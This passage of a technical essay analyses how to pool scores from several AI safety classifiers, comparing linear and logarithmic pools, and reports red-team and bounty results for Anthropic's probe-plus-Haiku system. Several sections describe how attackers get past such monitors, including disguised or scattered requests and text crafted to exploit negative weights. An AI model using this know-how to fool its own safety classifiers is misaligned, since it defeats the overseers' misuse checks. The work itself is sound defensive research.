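$$p^{*} = \frac{\int_0^{p_{\mathrm{lin}}} t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}\,dt}{\int_0^{1} t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}\,dt}$$

The operator fits α and β to labelled data. If both are 1, the formula leaves the average unchanged. If they are equal and greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped and pushes scores away from 0.5. In the two-classifier example, setting both to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.942 and 0.2 into 0.058, which are almost exactly the true shares, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended the approach to forecasts of whole distributions, with case studies on stock returns and daily maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport.

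These proofs assume that each classifier is calibrated, but many guard models are overconfident. Averaging overconfident classifiers can cancel some of their error, so an operator should measure the pool's calibration before pushing its scores toward 0 or 1.

### What recalibration can restore

Recalibrating the pooled score alone can sometimes recover the more informative classifier's score exactly. Suppose A always returns 0 or 1 and is always right, while B returns 0.5 on every exchange. Their average is 0.25 when A returns 0 and 0.75 when A returns 1, so a curve that maps 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1 recovers A's score.

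If B and C vary, exchanges with different scores from A can have the same average, and recalibrating the average can't separate them. Take the exchanges that pool to 0.34. Suppose that one in 20 has scores of 0.9999, 0.01 and 0.01 from A, B and C, that the rest have three scores of 0.34, and that A's score is the probability of harm whatever B and C return. About 37% of these exchanges are harmful, so a perfectly recalibrated pool returns 0.37 for all of them. That figure is calibrated, but it is far too low for the exchanges that A scored 0.9999.

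The running example has the same problem. A beta transform with both parameters at 3 turns its two pooled scores into 0.494 and 0.500. A steep enough curve could give the Bayes answers of 0.91 and 0.999. But three scores of 0.5, which are no evidence at this base rate, pool to slightly more than the scores in the second version of the example. If the curve preserves the order of the pooled scores, it must also give an exchange with three scores of 0.5 a probability of harm of at least 0.999.

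*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes another way to correct underconfidence, which is to drop the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging. This suits a large crowd of similar forecasters, but it makes the problem worse here. With A, B and C, it would leave only B's 0.30, however certain A was.

### What the ceiling protects against

The cap on A's influence is useful when A is confidently wrong. Suppose an attacker finds a harmful prompt that A scores at 0.0001, while B and C both score it at 0.95. The linear pool is 0.63, so the system still blocks the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. The Bayes sum is 0.035, which would let it through.

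This protection has an exact form. The logarithmic loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The pool is never less than wᵢpᵢ, and its probability of a benign exchange is never less than wᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Whatever the truth, it follows that

$$\text{loss of the pool} \;\le\; \text{loss of classifier } i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

With three equal weights, the pool's loss on any exchange is at most 1.1 higher than the best classifier's loss on that exchange. In the attack above, A's loss is 9.2, the Bayes sum's is 3.4 and the linear pool's is 0.46. This protection increases the loss on exchanges where A is right. If the exchange in the running example is harmful and A returns 0.9999, the linear pool's loss is 0.69 and the Bayes sum's is below 0.001.

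Experiments on combining classifiers have often favoured the average. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) derived two rules from Bayes' theorem and compared them with several others. Their product rule assumes conditional independence and multiplies the classifiers' probabilities, with a correction for the base rate. For a yes-or-no question, this is the Bayes sum. To get the sum rule, they wrote each classifier's probability as the base rate times (1 + δ), multiplied out the product and dropped every term containing more than one δ. When the classes are equally common, the sum rule ranks them by their average probability.

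Dropping those terms is safe only if every δ is small, meaning that no classifier's score is far from the base rate. A's score of 0.9999 has a δ of almost 1 at a base rate of 50%, and about 99 at a base rate of 1%, so the derivation does not support averaging a near-certain verdict. Kittler and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications, and justify the sum rule by its performance instead.

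Their first experiment checked people's identities from a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording, using 37 genuine claims and 1,332 by impostors. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Voice was far better than the rest, at 1.4%, compared with 8.5% for the profile and 12.2% for the frontal photograph. In the second experiment, four classifiers of similar quality read 2,213 handwritten digits from American mail.

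| Rule | Identity checks: equal error rate | Digits: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Majority vote | not reported | 97.96% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.69% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.00% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.93% |

The identity test more closely resembles an ensemble with one strong member, and there an equal average had an error rate of 0.7%, half the best classifier's 1.4%. This evidence is weak because the difference is only about nine impostor claims, all made by the same 37 people, and a single false rejection would have been 2.7% of the genuine claims.

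The product rule did badly on digits because some classifiers returned a probability of exactly zero for the correct digit, and one zero makes the product zero. Kittler and colleagues list 20 digits that the best single classifier misread and averaging read correctly. On 15 of them, that classifier's probability for the right digit was 0.00. Capping the scores would have removed the exact zeros, so the product rule's 84.69% probably understates what a well-built version can do. Averaging still misread 43 digits, and at least one classifier had the right answer on 30 of them.

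Kittler and colleagues explain the sum rule's success by its lower sensitivity to estimation errors. If classifier i's probability for a class should be pᵢ but is off by a small amount eᵢ, the product for that class is multiplied by about 1 + Σ(eᵢ/pᵢ), while the sum is multiplied by 1 + Σeᵢ/Σpᵢ. Suppose one classifier should return 0.01 but returns 0.019, while two others correctly return 0.9. The product is then 90% too large, and the sum only 0.5%. Alkoot and Kittler (2000), in *Improving the performance of the product fusion strategy*, also report that the sum outperforms the product, especially when the probability estimates are very noisy.

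But multiplying doesn't always lose. When van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, trained several types of classifier on different features of digits, the product was among the three best rules, along with the mean and the median, and it was the best for linear classifiers. The choice remained a live research question, and two of that team's members joined Kittler and Duin to write Tax, Breukelen and colleagues (2000), *Combining multiple classifiers by averaging or by multiplying?*

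Digit recognition has ten classes, and a safety decision often has only two. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved that with two classes and two classifiers the arithmetic and geometric means are equivalent. The reason is a simple identity:

$$p_1p_2 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

The left side is positive when the product favours harm, and the right side is positive when the average exceeds 0.5, so the two rules choose the same class. This requires equal weights and a threshold of 0.5. With a third classifier, the rules can disagree. In the running example, the average falls just below 0.5 but the product favours harm.

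### The axiomatic case

Linear pooling also has a mathematical defence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out a theorem from the early 1980s by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event. Unanimity preservation means that if everyone holds the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities are the same.

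The theorem doesn't single out linear pooling when the only categories are harmful and benign, because a logarithmic pool also meets both requirements. The theorem does apply when classifiers spread their probabilities over several kinds of harm. Suppose two classifiers each give chemical weapons a probability of 0.5 and everything else 0.5. Both pools return 0.5 for chemical weapons. The operator then splits "everything else" into cyberattacks and benign use, to which the first classifier gives 0.45 and 0.05 and the second gives 0.05 and 0.45. The linear pool still gives chemical weapons 0.5. The normalised geometric mean, which is the logarithmic pool for several categories, gives 0.625, although neither classifier has changed its probability for chemical weapons. An operator who often revises the list of harms therefore has a practical reason to prefer the linear pool.

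The same theorem rules out giving a specialist extra weight on its own subject. Suppose a chemistry classifier assigns probabilities of 0.6 to chemical weapons, 0.2 to cyberattacks and 0.2 to benign use, while a cyber classifier assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If each classifier alone decides the probability of its own harm, the pooled probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1. This restriction is serious because real classifiers are often strong on one kind of input and weak on another.

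Preserving unanimity can also produce the wrong probability. If three independent, calibrated classifiers all return 0.8 at a base rate of 50%, the probability of harm is 0.985. A rule that returns 0.8 ignores the support each verdict gives the others. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair compromise between people's opinions, but not an epistemic one. Fairness is a reason to give committee members an equal say, but it isn't a reason to weight classifiers equally.

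### Not knowing which classifier is right

There is still one kind of uncertainty for which a linear pool is exactly the right calculation. Suppose that just one classifier is trustworthy on a given exchange, that the operator doesn't know which, and that wᵢ is the probability that it is classifier i. If the trustworthy classifier's score is the correct probability of harm, the law of total probability gives

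$$P(H) = \sum_i P(i \text{ is trustworthy})\,P(H \mid i \text{ is trustworthy}) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in disagreements between people. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) discusses David Christensen's case of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen holds that each friend should now give the two answers equal credence. A linear pool with equal weights also splits the probability equally between $43 and $45, and puts none on $44. Adam Elga's equal weight view generalises this to any two people who seemed equally likely to answer a question correctly before they looked at it.

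The argument depends on the friends being peers, with the same evidence and equal ability. Elkin and Pettigrew also describe Jennifer Lackey's example of a colleague who insists that 2 + 2 is not 4. His disagreement is no reason to doubt the sum, and it suggests that he isn't a peer. When tests have shown that A is far more reliable than B and C, equal weights don't reflect what the operator knows.

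If the operator is 98% sure that A is working properly on this exchange and splits the remaining 2% equally between B and C, scores of 0.9999, 0.30 and 0.20 pool to 0.985. The ceiling on the pooled probability when B and C return zero is then the operator's confidence in A, which is a sensible limit. To set weights this way, the operator has to estimate how often A fails on this kind of exchange, including under attacks designed to fool it, and can't get that estimate from A's own score.

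## What does logarithmic pooling do with a near-certain verdict?

A linear pool limits what A can contribute because no probability exceeds 1. Log-odds have no such limit, and for a yes-or-no question a logarithmic pool is an average of log-odds. The general definition covers any number of categories. For each category, the operator raises every classifier's probability to the power of that classifier's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

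$$p_{\log}(j) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(j)^{w_i}}{\sum_k \prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The numerator is a weighted geometric mean. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of two forecasts for sun, cloud and rain, one of 60%, 36% and 4% and the other of 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the geometric means are 67%, 13% and 9%. These add up to 89%, and rescaling them to total 100% gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

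When the only categories are harmful and benign, dividing the first pooled probability by the second cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\ln\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

In the running example, A, B and C have log-odds of 4.60, −0.85 and −1.39. With equal weights the average is 0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. If A returns 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the average rises to 2.33 and the probability to 0.91.

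### Fixed weights, growing influence

A's weight is one third in both versions of the example, but its influence grows because its log-odds move further from zero. Raising A's probability of harm from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies its odds by 101, which multiplies the logarithmic pool's odds by the cube root of 101, or about 4.7. In the linear pool, the same change raises the pooled odds by about 1%.

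Differentiating the logarithmic pool gives its sensitivity to a small change in A's score:

$$\frac{\partial p_{\log}}{\partial p_A} = w_A\,\frac{p_{\log}(1-p_{\log})}{p_A(1-p_A)}$$

In a linear pool, this sensitivity always equals A's weight, which is 0.33 here. In the logarithmic pool, it is 7.2 when A returns 0.99 and about 270 when A returns 0.9999. A classifier therefore has more influence on the exchanges where it is confident, and the operator never has to recompute a weight.

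Logarithmic pooling also removes the ceiling on how far A can raise the pooled probability, although A's weight still limits its effect. With B and C at 0.30 and 0.20, the pool exceeds 0.5 if A returns anything over 0.90, but A would have to return about 0.9999999 for the pool to exceed 0.99.

With equal weights, a suitable threshold on the logarithmic pool also reproduces the Bayes sum's decisions. The pooled log-odds are the sum of the classifiers' log-odds divided by n, so the pool ranks all exchanges exactly as the Bayes sum does. No threshold on the linear pool could separate scores of 0.9999, 0.01 and 0.01 from three scores of 0.34, because both sets average 0.34. Their logarithmic pools are 0.50 and 0.34. Suppose that 1% of traffic is harmful, that all three classifiers are calibrated for that traffic, and that the operator wants to block whenever the Bayes sum gives a probability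 of harm above 0.5. The matching threshold is two thirds of the base rate's log-odds, or −3.06, which is a pooled score of 0.045.

### The veto

Scores near zero have as much force as scores near one, which helps when they are right. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and finds nothing, so she gives it a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third. A linear pool gives that bed 49.98%, while a logarithmic pool with equal weights gives it 94.6%.

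The same property is dangerous when a confident score is wrong. Suppose A returns 0.9999 on a harmful exchange and a second classifier wrongly returns 0.000001. Their log-odds are 9.21 and −13.82, the average is −2.30, and the pooled probability is 0.09. A linear pool would have returned 0.50.

An exact zero is a veto. Its log-odds are minus infinity, so any classifier with a positive weight can force the pool to zero, whatever the others return. If one classifier returns exactly 0 and another exactly 1, both products in the definition are zero and the pool is undefined. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), which is about learning the weights of this pool, mentions a property that explains the veto. The logarithmic pool is the distribution p with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence to the individual forecasts:

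$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i) = \sum_j p(j)\,\ln\frac{p(j)}{p_i(j)}$$

This quantity is infinite if p gives any probability to a category that classifier i gives zero probability. The average is therefore finite only if p also gives that category zero.

Weights offer limited protection. If the second classifier's weight is 0.1 and A's is 0.9, the false score of 0.000001 leaves the pool at 0.999, but an exact zero makes the pooled score zero at any positive weight. An occasional extreme score is a bigger problem than a constant bias, because no threshold can cancel an error that appears on only a few exchanges. A classifier that returned 0.000001 on every exchange would lower all the pooled log-odds by the same amount, and a lower threshold would cancel the effect.

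The remedy is to limit each classifier's scores to the most extreme values its test results support. Suppose the second classifier caught all of 300 harmful test inputs. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, so at a base rate of 50% the test doesn't justify a score much below 0.01. With 0.01 as the floor, the pooled score is 0.91 instead of 0.09. A's 0.9999 needs the same scrutiny, because the limits should depend on the evidence for each classifier, not on the operator's general opinion of it.

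### The scoring rule behind each pool

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) traces the difference between the two pools to two ways of paying forecasters. A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their real probabilities. If outcome j occurs and the forecaster gave it probability p(j), the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, pays 2p(j) − Σₖp(k)², and the logarithmic rule pays ln p(j).

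For a yes-or-no question, consider how much more a forecaster earns if the exchange turns out to be harmful than if it turns out to be benign:

$$\text{quadratic: } 4p-2 \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic: } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Neyman and Roughgarden choose the pooled forecast for which this difference equals the weighted average of the individual differences. That forecast is the linear pool under the quadratic rule and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic rule.

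The choice between the pools therefore depends on how much an operator cares about small differences near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same under the quadratic rule but very different under the logarithmic rule. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) justifies the quadratic rule by assuming that the thresholds at which people act are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Misuse screening doesn't fit that assumption well. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 0.01, and scores of 0.001 and 0.02 should lead to opposite decisions. Those scores differ by 3.0 in log-odds, but by only 0.08 on the quadratic rule's scale, which runs from −2 to 2.

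The logarithmic pool also comes with a guarantee. Its logarithmic loss is lower than the weighted average of the classifiers' losses by an amount that doesn't depend on the truth:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{loss}_i - \text{loss}_{\text{pool}} = -\ln \sum_k \prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}$$

In the first version of the running example, this gain is 0.57. If the exchange is harmful, the classifiers' average loss is 0.94 and the pool's is 0.38. If it is benign, the losses are 1.73 and 1.16. No other forecast guarantees as large a gain, because raising the probability of one outcome lowers the probability of the other, which reduces the gain in one of the two cases. This is the "max-min" optimality in the paper's title.

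However, an average of losses is a poor benchmark when a single loss can be enormous. In the example with the false 0.000001, A's loss is almost zero and the second classifier's is 13.8, so the average is 6.9. The logarithmic pool's loss of 2.4 is well below that average, but the linear pool's loss is 0.69. The linear pool's guarantee is relative to the best classifier's loss on each exchange, which is much more useful if the operator mainly worries that one classifier will be confidently wrong.

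### How much should the weights add up to?

Averaging log-odds amounts to averaging the classifiers' evidence, but Bayes' rule adds independent evidence. Neyman's generalised logarithmic pool covers both by letting the weights add up to any total:

$$\ell = \ell_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\ell_i - \ell_0)$$

Here ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the base rate and ℓᵢ is the log-odds of classifier i's score. If every weight is one, the formula is the Bayes sum with its base-rate correction, which is exact for calibrated, conditionally independent classifiers. Genest and Schervish (1985) derive a product formula under the same independence assumption in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*. If the weights add up to one, ℓ₀ drops out and the formula is the ordinary logarithmic pool, which is right when all the classifiers have the same evidence. Extremising moves a pooled probability further from the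 base rate than the plain average does, which in this formula means choosing weights that add up to more than one.

A coin example shows why the best total weight often lies between one and the number of classifiers. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two people forecast tomorrow's flip after each has seen one flip land heads. Each should forecast 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, Neyman notes that it should be 3/4.

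Weights of one would give 4/5, which is too high because the two flips both depend on the coin's bias and so are still related once tomorrow's result is known. Weights of 0.79 each, a total of 1.58, give the correct answer of 3/4, and they are also correct for two tails and for one of each. Two safety classifiers that both respond to how suspicious a text looks would be related in a similar way.

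Neyman derives the exact weights for a model in which the classifiers' raw signals follow a joint normal distribution. The means are μ on harmful inputs and −μ on benign ones, the covariance matrix Σ is the same for both, and the base rate is 50%. The correct combination is then a generalised logarithmic pool with weights

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mu_i}\,\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)_i$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of classifier i's signal. If n classifiers are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation ρ within each class, the total weight simplifies to

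$$\sum_i w_i = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The table applies these totals to the running example. A, B and C are not equally informative, so the figures only illustrate how much the total matters.

| Correlation ρ | Total weight for three classifiers | Pool when A returns 0.99 | Pool when A returns 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
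| close to 1 | close to 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

As n grows, the total weight approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred equally good classifiers should get a total weight of just under 2.

Neyman also describes a result by Babichenko and Garber that doesn't require normal distributions. Suppose the evidence consists of independent pieces and each classifier uses some of them. The weights are right if, for every piece, the weights of the classifiers that use it add up to one. For example, if there are three pieces and three classifiers each use a different pair, two classifiers use each piece, so each classifier should get a weight of one half.

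Studies of human forecasters support total weights above one. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a formula with one adjustable parameter to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. According to Neyman, they found that a total weight of 2 worked well, whatever the number of forecasters. In the normal model, that would correspond to a large group with a correlation of about 0.5. The post *Aggregating forecasts* gives a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the multiplier in an estimator of this kind, so 2 is not a universal value.

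Baron and colleagues offer two explanations for why averaged forecasts need extremising. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right forecast is 0.99, errors can raise it by at most 0.01 but can lower it by far more, so the average of several noisy forecasts tends to be too low. This affects the linear pool, but arguably not an average of log-odds. The second explanation, which applies to both pools, is that forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 0.5. Each may say 0.6 when their combined evidence would justify a much higher probability. If this caution multiplies everyone's log-odds by c, multiplying the average log-odds by 1/c undoes it.

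Calibrated scores are also too moderate in this sense, since each reflects only one classifier's evidence. When the two independent classifiers from the discussion of linear pooling both return 0.8, the logarithmic pool is also 0.8, although 94% of those exchanges are harmful. Doubling the pooled log-odds gives the correct 94%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) also concludes that weighted averages need extremising, but applies the correction directly to the linear average. For probabilities, that method can give a value above 1. If three classifiers return 0.9 at a base rate of 50%, doubling the average's distance from the base rate gives 1.3, while doubling the log-odds gives 0.988.

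Extremising can also make forecasts worse. Baron and colleagues found some cases in which the best multiplier was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. Many guard models are similarly overconfident, so extremising their raw scores may increase their error. The result also depends on the point from which forecasts are pushed. Baron and colleagues used 0.5, which suited their data because their forecasters gave probabilities for both "yes" and "no". If 1% of traffic is harmful and three classifiers all return 0.05, each score is evidence of harm because it exceeds the base rate. Doubling the log-odds of 0.05 gives a probability of 0.003, which is below the base rate, whereas doubling the distance from the base rate's log-odds gives 0.22.

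An operator who chooses the threshold from test data may not need to extremise. Multiplying every pooled log-odds value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system flags the same exchanges once the operator resets the threshold. The multiplier matters when the threshold is a probability based on the relative harm of missed detections and false alarms, or when people read the pooled output as a probability.

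### Updating before or after pooling

The traditional argument for weights that add up to one is an axiom called external Bayesianity. It requires the pooled forecast to be the same whether each forecaster updates on shared evidence before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to a 1964 work by Madansky.

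Suppose the operator learns that an account has a history of misuse, which is ten times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones. This adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the log-odds. In the logarithmic pool,

$$\sum_i w_i(\ell_i + \ln 10) = \sum_i w_i\ell_i + \ln 10 \sum_i w_i$$

so the order makes no difference if the weights add up to one. In the running example, with A at 0.99, both orders give 0.96. The linear pool gives 0.91 if the operator pools first and 0.84 if the operator updates each score first. With three weights of one, updating each score first would count the account's history three times.

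Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one is the only rule that satisfies the axiom. This property is convenient when the base rate changes, because a new base rate multiplies every classifier's odds by the same factor. If all the classifiers are calibrated for the same base rate, the operator can pool first and then correct the result once.

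The axiom covers only shared evidence, and *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that it doesn't apply when the sources have distinct data. Dietrich and List therefore propose a different axiom for private evidence, individualwise Bayesianity. If one forecaster learns something the others don't know, the pooled odds should change by the full likelihood ratio of that evidence. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that the two axioms conflict, since a rule that multiplies unweighted probabilities satisfies the private-evidence axiom but fails external Bayesianity. In the running example, A's move from 0.99 to 0.9999 represents extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 101. If only A has that evidence, the pooled odds should rise by that full factor, but with a weight of one third they rise by a factor of 4.7.

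Safety classifiers fall somewhere between these cases. They share evidence in the sense that they all score the same exchange, but each has learned to detect different features of it, and a probe reads activations that a separate guard model never receives. Neither axiom determines the total weight, which depends on how much the classifiers' evidence overlaps.

The earlier chemical weapons example showed that splitting a category can change the other probabilities in a logarithmic pool but not in a linear one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no externally Bayesian formula can avoid such changes. But *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that the logarithmic pool stays consistent when someone rules a category out.

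In the same example, one classifier assigns probabilities of 0.5 to chemical weapons, 0.45 to cyberattacks and 0.05 to benign use, and the other assigns 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. If the operator rules out a cyberattack, the logarithmic pool gives chemical weapons 0.77 whether the operator removes that category before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.72 if the operator removes it before pooling and 0.67 if after. Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected to this style of argument because a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Their objection has less force when an automated system acts on the pooled score as though it were a single belief.

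### A logarithmic pool in production

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic uses a logarithmic pool for the exchanges that its probe escalates. It weights the log-odds from the probe by 0.55 and those from a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.45, with the weights adding up to one. If the probe returned 0.99, Haiku 4.5 would have to return less than about 0.004 to bring the final score below 0.5. The system has its own threshold, so this example only shows how confident one classifier must be to outweigh the other.

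Both classifiers judge the response together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's previous system checked inputs and outputs separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking material or by having the model disguise its answer. During training, the probe averages log-odds over 16 consecutive tokens (word fragments), so that a single spike is less likely to flag a whole response. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

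The team tested combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. A language model graded each response for harmful detail, and the team set every classifier or pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe alone did almost as well as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller fine-tuned model, but it flagged more benign scientific requests than either model. Pooling the probe with Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pooling the two fine-tuned models helped much less.

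This is probably because the probe has a lower rank correlation with Haiku 4.5. In the normal model above, a second classifier of similar quality adds more when its correlation with the first within a class is lower.

The team chose each pair's weight to minimise attack success on the same exchanges it used to report results, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated. The bias is probably small for the probe and Haiku 4.5, because equal weights, which need no tuning, were close to optimal. The small number of successful attacks is a bigger limitation. The best version of the probe alone let through about 1.4%, or roughly 100 exchanges, so small differences between weightings reflect only a few exchanges.

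This result doesn't show that an operator should weight A, B and C equally, because the probe and Haiku 4.5 were about equally good, while one classifier in the running example is far better than the others. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't compare averaging log-odds with averaging probabilities. Their test can't distinguish a logarithmic pool from an unweighted sum of log-odds either, because they set the threshold by refusal rate, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would flag exactly the same exchanges as weights of 1 and 1.

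The full system then faced about 1,736 hours of attacks by people competing for bounties. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They compare four systems:

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
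|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then logarithmic pool | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The attackers needed 30 hours to find the single high-risk vulnerability in the pooled system, and nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. The system clearly saves computation, mainly because it escalates only 5.5% of traffic to Haiku 4.5.

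The evidence for better protection is weaker. If the pooled system were as vulnerable as the single exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one high-risk vulnerability almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, but attackers refine the same idea over many tries. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the team changed some target questions and the bounties between campaigns. The attacks tested the probe, the escalation threshold, Haiku 4.5 and the pool together, so the low rate can't be attributed to the pooling rule.

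## How much does a weaker classifier add to a strong one?

The two classifiers that Anthropic pooled were about equally good. When classifiers are as unequal as A, B and C, whether a weaker one helps at all depends on how well it separates harmful from benign inputs and how much its errors overlap with those of the stronger one.

### A model with two scores

The normal model that Neyman uses to derive log-odds weights also applies to two classifiers of unequal quality. Suppose their raw scores, x₁ and x₂, have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r within each class, and their mean scores are d₁ and d₂ higher for the harmful class than for the benign class.

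The distance d is the classifier's separation. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs, a classifier with a separation of 3 detects 75% of harmful inputs, and one with a separation of 1 detects 9%.

The weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ also has a separation, which is the gap between its two class means divided by its standard deviation within a class:

$$D = \frac{w_1d_1 + w_2d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2r\,w_1w_2}}$$

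Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves D unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Setting the derivatives to zero gives, up to a common factor, w₁ + r w₂ = d₁ and r w₁ + w₂ = d₂. The solution is

$$w_1 \propto d_1 - r\,d_2, \qquad w_2 \propto d_2 - r\,d_1$$

and with these weights the combined separation is

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1d_2}{1-r^2} = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r\,d_1)^2}{1-r^2}$$

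The last term is what the weaker classifier contributes. It is never negative, and it is zero when r = d₂/d₁, because the weaker score is then only a noisier copy of the stronger one.

If d₁ = 3, d₂ = 1 and the scores are uncorrelated within each class, the best combination has a separation of 3.16, which raises detection from 75% to 80% at the same false-positive rate. If the within-class correlation r is 1/3, the separation stays at 3.00 and the weaker classifier adds nothing. A better second classifier can also add almost nothing if it is redundant. One with a separation of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first would raise the total only to 3.005, so the uncorrelated classifier with a separation of 1 would help more.

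An operator has to measure r separately on harmful and benign inputs. In a mixed sample, two good classifiers are correlated simply because both respond to harm. With separations of 3 and 1, r = 0 and equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, the correlation across the sample is 0.37. An operator who used that figure for r would conclude that the weaker classifier was useless, when in fact its errors are uncorrelated with the stronger one's and none of its information is redundant.

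### What a negative weight means

If r is 0.6, the formula gives the weaker score a weight of 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8 and the stronger one a weight of 2.4. The combined separation is 3.16, the same as with independent scores.

When two classifiers share a source of noise, the weaker score helps measure the noise in the stronger one. Suppose both respond to security vocabulary, which also appears in harmless questions. Benign exchanges average 0 on both classifiers, while harmful ones average 3 on the strong classifier and 1 on the weak one. An exchange scores 2 on the strong classifier and 1.2 on the weak one. Taken separately, both scores are evidence of harm, with likelihood ratios of 4.5 and 2.0. But given a strong score of 2, the expected weak score is 1.2 if the exchange is benign and only 0.4 if it is harmful. The high weak score therefore suggests that vocabulary raised both scores, and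 the correct combined ratio is 2.7. Multiplying the two ratios, which assumes the scores are independent, would give 9.

In log-odds, the correct weights here are +1.25 and −1.25. They improve on the strong classifier alone only while the correlation r exceeds 0.48. If an operator fixes these weights and r turns out to be 0, the combined separation is 2.53, well below the strong classifier's 3.00. With 100 labelled inputs, the standard error of a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.06, so sampling error alone could produce an estimate of 0.6 when the true value is close to 0.48. A change in traffic could shift r by much more.

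An attacker can also exploit a negative weight. Adding text that raises the weak score by two standard deviations, without affecting the strong one, would lower the combined log-odds by 2.5 and divide the estimated odds of harm by 12. The exchange would then pass because its weak score had risen. Requiring weights to be non-negative prevents this, and in the example it reduces the separation between harmful and harmless exchanges only from 3.16 to 3.00.

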